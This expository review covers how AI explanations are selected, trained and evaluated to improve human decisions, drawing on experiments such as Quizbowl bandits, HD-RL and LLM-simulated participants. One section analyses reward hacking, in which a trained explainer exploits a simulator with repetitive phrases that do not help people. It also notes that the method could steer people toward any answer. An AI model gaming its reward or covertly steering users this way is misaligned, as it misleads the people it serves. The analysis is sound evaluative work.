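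Participants saw the prediction alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and highlights on features with high ILIV-SHAP scores. The researchers had calculated these scores using estimates collected beforehand from other people. A note told participants that the highlights showed where the model got a significant amount of "human-complementary information".

With the AI that used all six facts, the reductions in people's average error, in percentage points, were:

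| What participants saw with the prediction | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP and ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

SHAP alone did not improve the predictions, as in most earlier experiments on ordinary explanations. The highlights improved them by about one percentage point, or $2,000 on a $200,000 house.

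With the AI that used four facts, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by only 5.31 points. The average reduction for this AI across all three displays was 5.96 points, so if the groups were about the same size, people without the highlights reduced their error by about 6.3 points on average. The highlights therefore seem to have made the AI less helpful when it had less to add.

It is also unclear why the highlights helped with the better AI. Participants couldn't understand Feature Y, so they couldn't check whether the model had used it sensibly. The highlights and the note may simply have persuaded them to move closer to the prediction, which would help whenever the AI had information they didn't. A group with randomly placed highlights could have tested this. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because they designed the task to give the AI information people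 lacked.

### What can go wrong with each approach

Showing only the relevant reasons can hide evidence that a model is working badly. In the age-guessing trial, one model's maps often marked the background of the photograph. A display that kept only the parts people consider relevant to age would show the face, and the model would look more sensible than it was. Lai and colleagues recommend keeping the other reasons visible in some form when faithfulness matters, for example by greying them out.

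Incomplete explanations can also make a system harder to understand. Miller describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the accuracy and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. People understood the recommender better with complete but partly inaccurate explanations than with accurate but incomplete ones, although they trusted it less. The experiment tested understanding rather than decisions, so a short selection could still be better for someone who only has to accept or reject a recommendation.

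A greater danger is that selecting what people find relevant will confirm their mistakes. If most people wrongly choose resistance training for Natalie because they think only about muscle, a system trained on their opinions will treat flexibility as irrelevant and grey it out. Asking more people won't help if they share the misconception. Lai and colleagues suggest asking experts instead, but then the display would no longer match what its user finds relevant.

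Surprising reasons have the opposite problem, since the person may reject a correct reason that doesn't fit what they believe, or accept a bad one because they assume the AI knows better. In the exercise experiment, after seeing contrasts with the predicted choice, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking answered 52% of the later questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who scored low. Contrasts may therefore help people less if they are reluctant to reconsider.

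Surprise alone is also a poor reason to select something. If a model treats "this" as a negative word, its reasoning is surprising but useful only as a warning. Lai and colleagues say that surprising reasons can teach people something new if someone can first verify that the model's process is correct. Without that check, a display meant to show people what they have missed could end up showing mostly the model's errors.

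### When each should win

A rough way to choose is to ask who is more likely to be right when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is then right in this share of their disagreements:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

In the beer-review experiment described earlier, people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, so the AI would be right in about 54% of disagreements. An explanation that always persuaded people to accept the AI's answer would replace a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 46%. It would be better to help people recognize the AI's bad reasons, as the greyed-out words seem to do.

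In the exercise task, by contrast, the AI is 71.4% accurate and people are 30% accurate. When only one of them is right, it would be the AI about 85% of the time. There are seven possible answers, so both can also be wrong. Correcting people makes sense here, especially if they will later have to choose without help.

These averages can hide important exceptions. An AI may be better than physicians overall but worse for patients with pacemakers, and its summary shouldn't try to correct the physician's judgement about those patients. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using contrasts when the AI is confident in its answer. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy on similar cases.

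When the AI has good grounds to correct someone, it can still start from their reasons. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' examples, a clinician would choose medication B, but the AI recommends A. The explanation starts with B's advantages, which are that it suits most patients and takes less time, and then adds that A is less likely to interact with this patient's other drugs. The clinician can check the patient's drug list and stay with B if the AI has misread it.

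## Can a system learn from people's decisions what to show?

A system can learn which explanations to show by trying several kinds and recording how well people decide with each. Its designers then don't have to assume in advance whether people need familiar or surprising reasons. People have made better decisions with explanations chosen this way, but the clearest gains came from systems that had good information about the right answer and could have told people the answer directly.

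### Choosing a display for each quiz question

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) tested the idea on Quizbowl, a trivia game. Each question has four or five clues, starting with the most obscure, and appears one word at a time. Players can interrupt at any point to answer but get only one attempt.

Every player saw an AI's current best guess, which the software updated every four words. It could also show:

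- Alternatives: the AI's top five guesses, with its confidence in each.
- Evidence: four similar questions from the AI's training data.
- Highlights: colored marks on the words that mattered most in the question, and on the same words in the evidence.
- Autopilot: a color that tells the player whether to answer now. It recommends answering when the AI's confidence in its first guess is more than 0.05 above its confidence in the second.

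Feng and Boyd-Graber allowed five combinations of evidence and highlights, each with or without the alternatives and with or without the autopilot, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 configurations. A program called the selector picked one at the start of each question.

The selector's reward was the player's expected wins, an estimate from past games of how likely a correct answer at a given point in the question is to beat an opponent. A correct answer is worth 0.3 halfway through the question but only 0.05 at the end, so an explanation that takes too long to read lowers the reward even if the player answers correctly.

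### How LinUCB picks a configuration

A selector that always uses the configuration with the best record so far may never discover a better one, but every trial of a bad configuration costs the player points. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Feng and Boyd-Graber used a bandit algorithm called LinUCB, which in its standard form repeats four steps:

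1. Describe the situation as a list of numbers, x. Here the list included the AI's confidence, the player's accuracy so far and a numerical representation of the question.
2. For each configuration a, predict the reward as a weighted sum θₐ · x. The weights θₐ come from the rewards that a has earned so far.
3. Add a bonus for uncertainty, so that the score is θₐ · x + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x). The matrix Aₐ records the situations in which the selector has already tried a. The bonus is large if few of them resemble x, and α controls how much the selector experiments.
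4. Show the configuration with the highest score, observe the reward, and update θₐ and Aₐ.

Suppose x is always 1 and α is 0.3. Aₐ is then one plus the number of times the selector has shown a, and the predicted reward is a's total reward divided by Aₐ. Highlights have a total reward of 1.80 from eight questions, and evidence has a total of 0.68 from three.

| Configuration | Predicted reward | Bonus | Score |
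|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Evidence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

LinUCB shows the evidence because it has shown evidence less often, even though evidence has a lower predicted reward. If the player then earns nothing, the score for evidence falls to 0.27, and LinUCB shows highlights next.

### What the quiz players achieved

Twenty crowdworkers each answered 60 questions alone. Twenty trivia enthusiasts played a live tournament with 144 new questions, and the researchers sorted them by skill into three rooms after every round. Different players saw the selector's choices, all the explanations, the autopilot only, or a random configuration for each question. Some crowdworkers saw only the AI's guess. The researchers also calculated how the AI would score alone if it always followed the autopilot.

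Among the experts, players with the selector had the highest average score. They beat the AI alone and the players who saw everything, and their lead over those players grew as the game went on. Crowdworkers with the selector did only slightly better than those who saw everything, and about as well as the AI alone.

For about the first 60 questions of the experts' games, the selector ranked alternatives highest, perhaps because they are the easiest to interpret. It then settled on ranking highlights in the question first, evidence second and alternatives last. Feng and Boyd-Graber had found the same ranking in an earlier experiment. The crowdworkers' games ended after 60 questions, which may be one reason the selector helped them so little.

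The groups were very small, with about four crowdworkers or five experts in each if the researchers divided the players equally. One strong player could noticeably raise a group's average, and asking each person more questions doesn't fix this. Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance test, and an expert's score depended on how quickly the others in the room answered. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that selecting explanations beats showing them all. The ranking is a better sign that the selector learned something real, because it matched the earlier result, which the selector had no access to.

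*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also used bandits to learn which form of support suits each person, starting with no information about them. Personalization isn't always worthwhile. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) used records from an online tutoring system to compare policies that adapt help to each student with policies that choose what works best for students overall. The non-personalized policies may do about as well and may take less time to learn.

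### Making the most of a few human trials

Human trials are expensive, so in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) tried an early method for reducing the number needed to find accurate models that people could follow easily. They trained 500 decision trees on each of several datasets and timed machine learning researchers as they worked out what a tree would predict. After each round, a statistical model estimated how long people would take with the untested trees. Much like LinUCB, the software then picked the next tree to test by favoring those that might be quick to follow, including trees with uncertain estimates.

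In the tests with people, response times fell over ten rounds on both datasets. The search arrived at trees with few nodes and short paths for classifying mushrooms but at trees that used few features for predicting incomes, and no single rule about simplicity would have led to both.

Lage and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the right measure of simplicity. Using that measure on a few cases could find a better model than using the wrong one on many. This supports learning from people even when data are limited. But in a pilot study, crowdworkers' times varied too much for the method to be affordable, and people who follow a tree quickly may still make bad decisions with it.

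### Learning from past decisions

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learned a policy from decisions they had already collected, so nobody had to use a partly trained system. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. The software could give no help, show only an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer both on request.

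The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people while varying the type of help largely at random. They then used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward Q(s, a) of giving help a in situation s. After each decision it makes the adjustment

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the size of the adjustment, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. To optimize immediate accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, which makes Q an estimate of how often people answer correctly with that type of help. They trained another policy to improve how accurately people later answer questions without AI.

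There were 64 situations, defined by facts such as how much the person enjoyed demanding thinking, what they already knew and whether the AI was right. The 142 people each made 24 decisions in the part of the study with help, 3,408 in total. With four types of help, that is only about 13 decisions per combination of situation and help type.

Despite the limited data, the accuracy policy led to better decisions in two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, participants who enjoy demanding thinking were right 75% of the time with this policy, compared with 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, the participants who outperformed the AI were those who enjoy such thinking less, and they were right 77% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI.

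However, the policy had access to the correct answers. It mostly gave a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right, and often withheld help when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this access is unrealistic, and used it as a simple substitute for the AI's uncertainty. When there are only two options, information that the recommendation is wrong also reveals the right answer. A real system would have to rely on an estimate of the AI's confidence, and the benefit would shrink if that estimate were poor.

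Improving what people learned was harder. In the first experiment, the learning policy beat the accuracy policy only for people who get less enjoyment from demanding thinking, and in the second it made no significant difference. People in that group who took part in the second experiment learned more when they always saw explanations without recommendations than when they saw both, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. A system trained on immediate accuracy therefore might not select a display that helps people learn.

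### Training a language model to write the explanation

The selectors described so far choose among displays that people designed. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a language model to write the explanation. They used reinforcement learning, which scores each of the model's outputs and makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Their method, HD-RL, bases the score on whether an explanation should lead people to the right decision.

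The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT's release. GPT 5.4 summarized each one and wrote a new post from the summary. This produced 2,260 pairs. The researchers used 60% of them to learn how people respond to explanations, 25% to train the explanation model and 15% for the final test.

Each explanation listed two to six things to look for, such as informal expressions or evenly balanced sentences, without giving a verdict. Three leading language models wrote explanations for the first set of posts, and the researchers kept the two that differed most for each post. On a public website, 2,452 volunteers then made 21,263 decisions, about four for each combination of post and explanation.

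The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. They recognized 61.2% of the human posts but 41.2% of the AI posts. The explanations often pointed to emotional or informal language even when an AI had written the post, which made the post seem human. On AI posts, the volunteers were right 65.3% of the time if the explanation's wording suggested an AI, and 37.3% if it suggested a person.

The researchers used these decisions to train a behaviour model, which they call a simulator. An open language model, Qwen 3.6, converts the post and the explanation into 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each use these numbers to estimate the probability that a person will answer "AI", and the simulator averages their estimates.

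The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of people's individual decisions on posts it had not seen. A similar model without the explanations predicted only 60.8%, so the simulator responds to what the explanation says. Shu and colleagues compare the 71.0% with a maximum of 72.9%, calculated by predicting each pair's most common answer. But this maximum is too high for new decisions. If four people answered by tossing coins, nobody could predict their answers, yet on average 69% would match the group's most common answer. The true maximum is probably well below 72.9%, which makes 71.0% surprisingly high. The data are public, so other researchers can investigate this.

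For the next stage, the researchers froze the simulator, so its predictions could no longer change. The explanation model, also a version of Qwen 3.6, wrote eight explanations for each post. If q is the simulator's predicted chance that a person will answer correctly, the explanation's reward is

r = max(1 + ln q, −5)

The software then compares each reward with the other seven:

Aₖ = (rₖ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

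Training makes explanations with a positive Aₖ more likely and those with a negative Aₖ less likely. It also penalizes explanations that are long or depart too far from how the original model writes. The reward depends on who wrote the post, but the explanation model never receives this information, so it has to infer which wording will lead people to the right answer. If the reward favored a different answer, the same method would train the model to write explanations that steer people towards that answer.

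### Did people do better with the trained explanations?

The researchers tested the trained models with 693 participants, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 posts not used in training. Each participant saw explanations from one of four versions of Qwen, each trained with a different reward. The table gives participants' estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

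| What the training rewarded | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted correct decisions by people (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Predicted correct decisions by a language model acting as a person | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers by the explanation model itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Explanations that an AI judge preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

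HD-RL's advantage over each alternative was statistically significant, and most of it came from AI posts. The AI judge did very poorly, because even for AI posts, more than 83% of the explanations it preferred focused on features people associate with human writing.

The experiment had no group without explanations, and no group that saw explanations from the original, untrained Qwen. It therefore shows that HD-RL beat three other training methods, but not that people did better than they would have with the post alone.

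The groups also differed in size, with 230 people in the HD-RL group and 136, 119 and 208 in the others, in the order of the table. Differences this large would almost never occur if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, though Shu and colleagues attribute them to random assignment. Perhaps the chances weren't equal, or more people left some groups before making a decision. Uneven dropout would make the groups less comparable.

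It is also unclear how the explanations helped people. The trained explanations describe AI posts with words like "carefully balanced" and "smooth", and human posts with words like "awkwardness". People may have taken these words as a verdict and followed it. This would resemble the Trojan explanations described earlier, in which word choice encodes the answer.

Showing people an AI's answer might have worked better. The version of Qwen trained to answer correctly identified the author 85.7% of the time, so anyone who followed its answers would have done much better than any group in the experiment. The researchers left out answers on purpose, to keep people from simply adopting the AI's view. Testing whether this worked would require people's results on the posts that the explanation model would misjudge. If people followed the hints on those posts too, the training had made them agree with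 the model more often without helping them notice its mistakes.

### Explanations that move the simulator but not people

Training rewards whatever the simulator rates highly, including explanations it rates highly by mistake. Suppose an AI wrote a post, and the model being trained produces three explanations for it:

| Explanation | Simulator's predicted chance of a correct decision | People's actual chance | Reward | Aₖ |
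|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes two suspiciously neat phrases | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Mentions the tone in general terms | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.31 | −1.10 |
| Repeats "carefully balanced" in every line | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 1.32 |

In the human data, the words "carefully balanced" often preceded the answer "AI", so the simulator gives "AI" a high probability after an explanation full of them. But no volunteer saw such a repetitive explanation, and people find it odd and ignore it. Training makes the system more likely to produce this explanation and slightly less likely to produce the one that helps people most. Explanations would steadily improve as measured by the simulator, while people's decisions got worse.

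The penalty for departing from the original model offers some protection. HD-RL subtracts 0.04 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If one explanation's reward is higher than another's by d, training eventually multiplies its odds against the other by e^(d/0.04). The repetitive explanation's reward is 0.37 higher than the helpful one's, so its odds could rise by a factor of about 11,000. It would remain rare if the original model wrote it once for every million times it wrote the helpful one, but if the original ratio were one to a thousand, the trained model would write it about eleven times as often as the helpful one.

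The penalty also keeps explanations close to the original Qwen's writing, when they should stay close to the explanations the simulator learned from, which three other models wrote. Averaging five networks reduces errors that only one of them makes, but all five rely on the same 5,120 numbers and may share mistakes. The reward's lower limit of −5 only affects very low predictions, so it does nothing about explanations that the simulator overrates.

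A better safeguard is to show people some of the trained model's explanations during training, add their decisions to the data and retrain the simulator. Researchers can also compare the accuracy the simulator predicts for the final explanations with the accuracy people achieve, since a large gap would reveal the problem. Shu and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their final experiment at least rules out the worst case, that a reward based on human decisions helps people no more than the alternatives do.

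The second row of their results shows that a simulator can also fail by imitating the wrong decision-maker. In that version, Qwen took the role of a participant and made the same number of decisions as the volunteers. It was right 76.4% of the time, and a simulator trained on its decisions predicted them very accurately. But people who saw the resulting explanations did much worse than those in the HD-RL group. Qwen could probably already recognize AI writing, so its decisions gave little information about which hints help people who can't.

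### Rewarding value to an ideal reader

Another option is to train on recorded outcomes without modelling people. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to find information in a text that adds to an existing recommendation. For example, the recommendation might be a risk score from a chest radiograph, and the text the radiologist's report.

Software first lists the findings that appear in many reports and uses past cases to estimate how each one, together with the risk score, relates to the disease. During training, the model proposes a set of findings for a patient. Its reward is how much showing those findings with the score would improve the ideal decision, divided by the improvement from the best available set. Findings that don't appear in the report get no reward. If no finding would improve the decision, the model gets the full reward for proposing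 none.

With the biopsy utilities used earlier, suppose the risk score is 0.45 and the patient has the disease. One finding would raise the estimated risk to 0.48 and another to 0.70. The first adds no utility because the best action is still no biopsy. The second changes the best action to a biopsy, which raises the utility from 0.5 to 1.

A system trained on this reward can't exploit a faulty model of human behaviour, but it can exploit errors in the estimated risks. The reward also doesn't penalize findings that people misunderstand or ignore. DecSum had a similar weakness, since its summaries were nearly ideal for the predictive model but barely helped people choose between restaurants. However, Guo and colleagues report that their method improved people's decisions in a preregistered content-moderation study.

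## How is a decision-focused summary evaluated?

Researchers evaluate a decision-focused summary by testing whether people who see it make better decisions than people who don't. They also need to compare it with randomly chosen content, because even random highlights have improved people's accuracy.

### Three measures of value

Guo and colleagues define three measures of an explanation's value. Let X be everything the person can see about the case, D the person's baseline decision, and R the rational agent benchmark.

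- Theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), the most that an ideal agent could gain from the information about each case.
- Human-complementary value is R(X) − R(D), the part of this gain that people's baseline decisions don't already capture.
- Behavioural value is B₁ − B₀, where B₁ and B₀ are people's average scores with and without the explanation.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation. An ideal agent who has X gains nothing from an explanation computed from X, so R(X) is the highest score anyone could reach with such an explanation. If the theoretic value is small, no explanation can help much.

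R(D) is the score of an ideal agent who sees only the person's decision and knows how such decisions have turned out. Suppose again that 30% of patients have the disease and that R(∅) is 0.5. The full record would raise the ideal agent's score to 0.62, so the theoretic value is 0.12. Physicians order a biopsy for 20% of patients, and 60% of those patients have the disease. The physicians therefore score 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. An agent who saw only their decisions would make the same ones, so R(D) is also 0.52 and the human-complementary value is 0.10. If physicians score 0.545 with an explanation, its behavioural value is 0.025, a quarter of the human-complementary value.

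The physicians' score can differ from R(D). If only 40% of the patients they selected had the disease, they would score 0.48, but R(D) would be 0.5, because the ideal agent would cancel the biopsies. An explanation that merely discouraged biopsies could then raise the physicians' score by 0.02 without giving them any information about individual patients. The behavioural value can therefore be larger than the theoretic value.

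The same approach gives the value of an explanation Z. R(Z) − R(∅) is what Z conveys on its own, and R(D, Z) − R(D) is what it adds to people's decisions. In Guo and colleagues' hospital data, similar cases and counterfactuals conveyed more on their own than LIME or SHAP scores, but all conveyed far less than the patient's record. An explanation with a low score can still help people understand the record. The data can't show whether any of these explanations did, because the "human" decisions came from rules applied to radiology reports.

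Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the measures in order. Estimating the theoretic value requires only past cases with known outcomes. If it is large enough, researchers can collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate the human-complementary value. They need to test the explanation on people only if it could still improve those decisions.

### Preventing a false perfect score

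The ideal agent's score is hard to estimate when the cases are texts or images. For example, every hotel review in a dataset may be different. An agent that learned from this dataset would have seen each review once, with its correct label, and would appear to judge them all perfectly.

Guo and colleagues prevent this by coarsening the data, which means treating similar cases as if they were the same:

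1. Split the past cases randomly into two parts.
2. Group similar explanations. Within each combination of explanation group and AI prediction, group similar cases.
3. Use the first part to calculate how often each outcome occurs in each group of cases, and find the best action for the group.
4. Apply these actions to both parts. Reject the grouping if the average score is at least 0.01 higher on the first part than on the second.
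5. Repeat with different numbers of groups, and keep the grouping with the highest score.

If 30 of the 40 reviews in a group are fake, the agent assigns a probability of 0.75 to a review from that group being fake. If the group contained only one review, the agent would be certain whether it was fake. Grouping the cases within the explanation groups ensures that the cases still contain at least as much information as the explanations.

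Coarsening also discards information, so people who read the original texts could in principle do better than the "ideal" agent. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that participants see the coarsened cases too. This would be awkward in practice, and the participants in the two experiments they reanalyzed had read the original reviews.

### What the reanalysis found

One of the two experiments was Bansal and colleagues' test with beer and book reviews. In the other, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

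For the beer and book reviews, the behavioural values of four types of explanation ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Guo and colleagues found that these explanations had almost no human-complementary value, and argue that researchers could have predicted the behavioural result by calculating that value first. But Guo and colleagues already knew the result, so the method still needs to be tested on an experiment that nobody has run yet.

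The hotel reviews gave a different result, and its interpretation depends on what the comparison group saw. People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. But the reported gains match a comparison with people who also saw the AI's answer. In the table, the accuracy for random highlights is an estimate based on the highlights' behavioural value.

| What people saw with the review and the AI's answer | Accuracy | Behavioural value (95% interval) |
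|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61.9% | – |
| Heatmap of the ten most important words | 72.5% | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Heatmap of random words | about 69% | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

Guo and colleagues explain the gains by how little of the available information people's decisions captured without explanations: about 0.1, which is a fifth of the theoretic value. These rounded figures put the theoretic value near 0.5, which would make the ideal agent almost perfect. Such performance is suspiciously high for a task on which the AI was right 87% of the time, so the coarsening may not have removed all the overfitting.

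### Why random highlights can improve decisions

Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, but they seem to have made people follow the AI more often. Since the AI was much more accurate than the participants, following it more often was enough to improve their accuracy.

A rough calculation suggests that the real heatmap worked mostly in the same way. People who saw it accepted 78.7% of the AI's answers. If they had accepted this share blindly, with no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, they would have been right

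0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%

of the time. They achieved 72.5%.

People accepted 73.4% of the AI's answers when the highlights were random, fewer than when they were real. Lai and Tan conclude that people could interpret something in the real highlights, but these may also just have looked more convincing. People were only about three percentage points more accurate with the real heatmap. With 1,600 judgements per group, the standard error of this difference is about 1.6 points, so the choice of words may have improved accuracy a little or not at all.

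Even a discouraging message about the AI's accuracy increased people's reliance on it. The message falsely told some participants that the AI was only 50% accurate, which would have made its answers worthless. They still did significantly better than people who read nothing about its accuracy. The advantage disappeared when the message added that the AI was correct 5 out of 10 times.

Better decisions don't show that an explanation's content was useful. People may have deferred to the AI just because it gave an explanation, which would have made their decisions worse if the AI had been less accurate than they were.

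### Proxy tasks and opinions

Many researchers use cheaper substitutes for trials in which people make the decision. In a proxy task, participants predict the AI's answer instead. Researchers also ask participants which explanation they trust or prefer.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both substitutes with photographs of food. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would say that fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate. In the real task, 102 other people answered that question themselves, most with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

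| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

Neither the proxy task nor people's preferences predicted their decisions in the real task. Accuracy in the proxy task did not differ between the types of explanation, but seeing similar plates made people much better at catching the AI's mistakes in the real task. Preferences reversed between the tasks, and people who made real decisions preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Each person saw only about three mistakes with each type of explanation, but repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

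Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when making a decision. A small follow-up supports this: eight of 11 people who did the real task while thinking aloud preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, so thinking aloud may change the behaviour researchers want to observe.

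The real task also had a group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation. This group was right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for people who saw explanations and 46% for people without AI. Explanations improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.02), but the comparison group had only 19 people, and accepting every AI answer would have given 75% accuracy.

### Training software to take the participant's place

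In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed screening explanations with software before testing them on people. For each type of explanation, they train a model, called an agent, on the information a participant would see and the correct answer to the participant's question. They then measure the agent's accuracy on new cases. High accuracy means the explanation contains information useful for the task.

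The study compared agents with crowdworkers on two questions about a model: whether increasing a given feature would raise the model's output, and whether its training data contained a particular error, in which missing values had been replaced with an average. Each group of 20 people practised on 15 examples and then answered 15 new ones. The table shows the agents' accuracy after 1,000 training examples for the feature question, and with 1,000 data points per example for the data-error question.

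| What they saw | Effect of a feature: agent | Effect of a feature: people | Data error: agent | Data error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly predicted that LIME would be better for one question and SHAP for the other, which is useful because a researcher who chose one method for both would have failed on one of them. But the agents were far more accurate than people, and small differences between agents didn't carry over to people. On the first question, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues recommend considering only statistically significant differences between agents.

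An agent of this kind doesn't tend to defer to the AI or skip difficult reading. In addition, the questions were about the model, so the results don't show that agents can predict how well people make decisions with a model's advice. Like testing DecSum's summaries on a model, screening explanations with agents is better at ruling them out than at showing that one will help.

### Language models as participants

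Researchers can also give the participant's instructions to a language model. For example, *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare concept-based explanations to find out which ones are worth testing on people.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 language models adapted versions of five human experiments. They argue that the models needn't match people's scores as long as they rank the explanations in the same order. Let μ(i) be people's average score with explanation i, and ε(i) the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The order is sure to be right if

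|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ(i) − μ(j)|

Suppose people score 60% with one explanation and 57% with another. A language model that scores 25 points higher than people with both explanations still ranks them correctly. If it scores 25 points higher with the first and 29 points higher with the second, its scores are 85% and 86%, and it ranks them in the wrong order. Scores for different explanations are often only a few points apart, so slightly uneven errors can reverse the ranking.

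In one of the experiments, healthcare professionals had used three types of explanation to improve a model's training data. For 12 of the 14 language models, the ranking of the explanations correlated positively with the human ranking, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero for only five. Half of the six possible rankings of three explanations correlate positively with the human one, so an average of seven in 14 models would do so by guessing. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside tests with people, not instead of them.

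Language models did worse at standing in for people in a test of reliance. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used an experiment in which 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI expressed three levels of certainty. With the order of the options balanced, the best of four language models was off from people's reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

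Its estimates of the differences between subjects were also off by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an average error of only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5. The language models dated from 2024, so newer ones might do better, but researchers would have to check this against people's decisions for each kind of task.

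*This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 paper on validating such simulations, describes a safer approach called statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with many simulated responses. In a simple version, suppose the simulated participants are right 70% of the time over thousands of cases, and real people are right 8 percentage points less often than the simulation on a random sample of those cases. The corrected estimate is then 62%. The simulation adds less precision when its errors are less consistent.

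### Judging market commentaries by the trades they lead to

*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* applied both human and simulated evaluation to financial news. Over 30 days, its researchers collected morning briefs and end-of-day reports from professional news channels, and had GPT-4o write two alternative versions. In one, software chose which stocks to cover based on measures such as price changes and trading volume. In the other, GPT-4o covered the stocks the journalists had mentioned.

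Three experienced investors and three language models used each text, with no other information, to pick stocks they expected to rise or fall within hours. They traded only when confident. The table gives simple averages of their accuracy when using the end-of-day reports.

| Author of the report and choice of stocks | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 46.9% | 61.9% |
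| GPT-4o, stocks chosen by market data | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, stocks mentioned by journalists | 54.8% | 57.8% |

The three language models and the three people ranked the reports in exactly opposite orders. The models all did best with the journalists' reports, and the people all did best with one of GPT-4o's versions. The researchers nevertheless recommend language models as standard investors for future evaluations, because their decisions are easier to reproduce. But that is of little use for choosing a report for people if people do better with a different report than the models do.

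The human results are uncertain. One investor's accuracy of 75% accounts for much of the average for the reports based on market data, and the other two investors did no better with those reports than with the ones journalists wrote. The investors could also trade different stocks after reading different reports, so the accuracies don't come from the same set of decisions. Nobody traded without a report, so the effect of each report on their decisions is unknown.

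The texts also changed how people traded. People made an average of 1.36 sell decisions with the journalists' morning briefs, compared with 0.56 and 0.96 with GPT-4o's two versions. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o emphasized good news. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference in trading or how much money the trades made or lost.

### Designing a trial

A sound trial of a decision-focused summary would randomly assign people to four groups. Everyone would see the case and the AI's answer. One group would see nothing else. The second would also see the full explanation, the third the summary, and the fourth a random selection from the full explanation that is as long as the summary.

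| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Summary and no explanation | Whether showing the summary improves decisions |
| Summary and full explanation | Whether people do better with less to read |
| Summary and random selection | Whether it matters which items people see |

The random selection should match the summary in appearance and wording, so that only the choice of items differs. Most of the experiments described earlier lacked at least one of these groups.

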